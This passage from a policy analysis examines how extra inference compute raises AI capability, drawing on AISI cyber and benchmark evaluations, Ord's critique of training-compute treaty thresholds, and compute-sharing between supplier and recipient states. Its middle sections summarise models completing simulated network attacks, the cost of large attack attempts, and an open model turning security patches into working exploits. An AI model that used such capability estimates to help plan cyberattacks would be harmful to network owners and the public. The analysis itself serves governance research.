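The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the highest budget. The mathematics result is less certain than it looks because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems.

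On HealthBench, by contrast, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. Medical advice is hard for a model to check by itself, which may explain the result, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that the grading or their general-purpose agent software could also be responsible.

The scoring method probably makes these gains larger than a recipient would see in practice. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model failed to identify which one, but a ministry that asks a question once has to use a single answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

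On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised the model's score by 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. On the same benchmark, splitting the budget among ten separate attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61%, provided somebody could pick out the right answer. The same split added less than three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where a single attempt needs many tokens to make progress. A recipient therefore gains most from extra compute where it can check the results, as in programming, formal mathematics and hacking.

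### Dangerous capabilities at larger budgets

Among dangerous capabilities, hacking has the best measurements of the gains from more run-time compute, and those gains are large. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the cost would not stop a state or even a small criminal group.

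AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI gives the following approximate figures for cyber tasks.

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| The frontier in July 2026 | 2 hours | 14 hours |

With equal token budgets, the better model keeps its lead, which grows slightly from 3 times to 3.5 times. But the weaker model with 50 million tokens does better than the stronger one with 2.5 million. A supplier with the better model therefore keeps its lead in practice only if it is also willing to use as much compute on each important task as the recipient does.

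Models achieve some results only with very large token budgets. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. A later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first to complete the attacks on both of AISI's simulated networks, though neither network has defenders who respond. AISI also cites a test in which a model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

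### Ord's case against relying on training compute

Ord argues that these gains weaken any rule that uses training compute to identify dangerous models. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations matches one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 operations, so a recipient could obey it and still reach the abilities it was meant to prevent. Ord's figure of 10,000 is plausible if inference compute can keep substituting for training compute over that range. At the rate from GPQA Diamond, making up for a thousandfold shortage of training compute would take about 3,000 times as many tokens.

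Someone who wants to break into one important network, or get one piece of information about a weapon, can spend a huge budget on that task alone. Ord therefore thinks more models could become good enough for certain kinds of misuse, even as using them that way for every task becomes too expensive. He also expects it to matter less who has a model's weights and more who has the inference compute to run it, which is what the supplier would be sharing.

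The first version of Ord's argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), held that large-scale inference would lower the importance of open-weight models. Eight months later he was more cautious on this point, writing that it would "somewhat" lower their importance.

One reply is that the gains from more run-time compute flatten. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens for models from every period he studied. He thinks this slightly weakens Ord's worry that a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^27, but he warns against discounting the effect. Newer models generally keep improving over more tokens before their scores flatten. His data also leave out making repeated attempts and selecting among them, the method best suited to tasks with checkable answers. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, all ten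 models that McFadyen and colleagues included were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Costs also rise steeply. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, going from 50 million tokens to a billion improves the score only as much as going from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so an attempt with a billion would cost about $850. A state could pay that for a thousand important tasks but not for all its public services. The protection that this high cost provides is temporary. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has fallen by a factor of about 73 a year. That figure is very uncertain, but even a much slower decline would soon make such attempts cheap.

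A supplier's best reply is that better-trained models benefit from extra compute too. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger one scored higher at every budget. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained five times as much from each additional token, although the smaller model gained more on some easier tests. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models with large budgets solve harder tasks, and solve them more reliably.

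That reply is about who is ahead, so it helps a supplier that only wants to keep its lead, but not a treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's reach. If a model below the limit can find serious flaws in power-grid software with a billion tokens, it hardly matters that a larger model would find them faster. Ord himself doesn't want governments to abandon training thresholds, partly because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with the most compute. He suggests adding capability tests that give models large amounts of run-time compute.

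### Three recipients with equal compute

Suppose three countries each receive enough compute to process 100 billion tokens a day (this ignores differences in model size). One uses the supplier's hosted frontier model, another runs the best open-weight model, and the third runs a model it trained itself two years ago.

| Model | Use gap | Building gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's hosted frontier model | Fewer copies, but equal quality | Still large in training chips; smaller in know-how |
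| Best open-weight model | Fewer copies, and about four to seven months behind | Still large in training chips; the recipient starts from a good model it can modify elsewhere |
| Recipient's own two-year-old model | Fewer copies, and far behind on hard tasks | Still large in training chips; the recipient has an experienced team |

The country with the hosted model gets the same quality of AI as the supplier's own users, unless the supplier keeps better models for itself. It gives up independence for this, but if the connection holds, the remaining use gap is in how much AI it can use.

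The recipient's gap in building models could also narrow, because a frontier model can help with AI research. ChinaTalk notes that automated research takes inference compute to run the research agents and training compute to carry out the experiments they propose. The recipient would have plenty of inference compute but only its own chips for training. Good advice from the model might help the recipient use those chips much better, but it couldn't replace a frontier training run.

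Ord describes a faster route to better models, called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer gives a model extra compute so that it performs better, trains a new model to match that performance without the extra compute, then repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,160 such rounds. In the first round, a recipient could use the hosted service to run the original model with extra compute, just as it could use the service to generate synthetic data. Later rounds would require running the recipient's own new model, which the service wouldn't allow. Ord is also unsure whether the method works for language models.

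The country with the open-weight model is moderately behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model that was almost seven months older. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months across all abilities since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities for the newer GLM-5.3.

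This lag remains when both sides have larger token budgets. AISI's comparisons on short tasks stayed the same when it raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until the eleventh of 32 steps and then got stuck.

An open model's owner can partly close the gap by using more tokens on each task than the supplier does. AISI estimated in February 2026 that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at a fixed budget, so a model six months behind would have a horizon about 2.4 times shorter. In the time-horizon figures above, using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon six or seven times as long. At that rate, about four times as many tokens per task would offset the six months. Open models are often cheap enough to make this practical. The 100 million tokens that cost $85 with Claude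 Opus 4.6 cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was also weaker.

This estimate assumes steady progress, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than the trend. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

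The country with the two-year-old model has the largest use gap. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of model capability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would put this country 28 points behind. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart. On cyber tasks, the same doubling time implies a horizon about 34 times shorter. To offset that with tokens alone, the country would need roughly 300 times as many per task, and its model would probably stop improving well before reaching that number. On "The Last Ones", the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had already leveled off within the token budgets that McFadyen and colleagues tested.

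A recipient that keeps training new models can do much better than this. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. Such a recipient may also have the smallest building gap in skill of the three recipients, since its team has already trained a large model.

Shared inference compute could change which model the recipient should train. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose a model's size N, its training tokens D and the number of attempts k together. Training takes 6ND operations, and making k attempts takes 2Nk operations for each token of an answer. With 10^24 training operations, the usual rule of 20 training tokens per parameter gives a model with about 91 billion parameters. The same compute could train an 8-billion-parameter model on 21 trillion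 tokens, and that model could make 11 attempts with the compute the larger model uses for one. Roberts and colleagues find that smaller models trained on more tokens do better when the user has enough compute for many attempts. They tested this only on models with fewer than a billion parameters and on simple tasks, so it may not hold for frontier models. If it does, inference compute from the supplier would help the recipient get better performance from its limited training compute.

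### How much compute the supplier shares

A quota of 100 billion tokens a day is enough for 2,000 hard tasks at 50 million tokens each. The same quota gives 10 million people 10,000 tokens each, so a country that used it for public services would have nothing left for difficult research or cyber operations. With ten times as much, it could do both. A quota therefore limits how many hard problems a country can work on, even when its model is as good as the supplier's.

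A quota is much less useful for preventing a few dangerous tasks. The country could stop its ordinary services for one day and use a billion tokens on each of 100 attempts at such a task. Any quota large enough for a national health service would allow this, so a supplier that fears a particular attack has to control which models the recipient can run and, if possible, what it uses them for.

Sharing more compute also doesn't necessarily let the recipient catch up. In Epoch AI's simple model, doubling either training or inference compute can double output, because an AI model trained with more compute needs less inference for the same work. A supplier that doubles both would quadruple its output, while a recipient that can double only its inference compute would double its output. Epoch AI expects this relationship to hold over a few orders of magnitude at most.

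The building gap is more sensitive to the quota, especially if the recipient has some training chips of its own. A small quota would leave little compute for rollouts, synthetic data or research agents once public services had used what they needed. A very large quota would let the recipient use nearly all of its own chips for updating weights and running experiments, while the supplier's chips handled the rest. A supplier that cares mainly about the building gap should therefore consider the recipient's training chips as well as its population when setting the quota.
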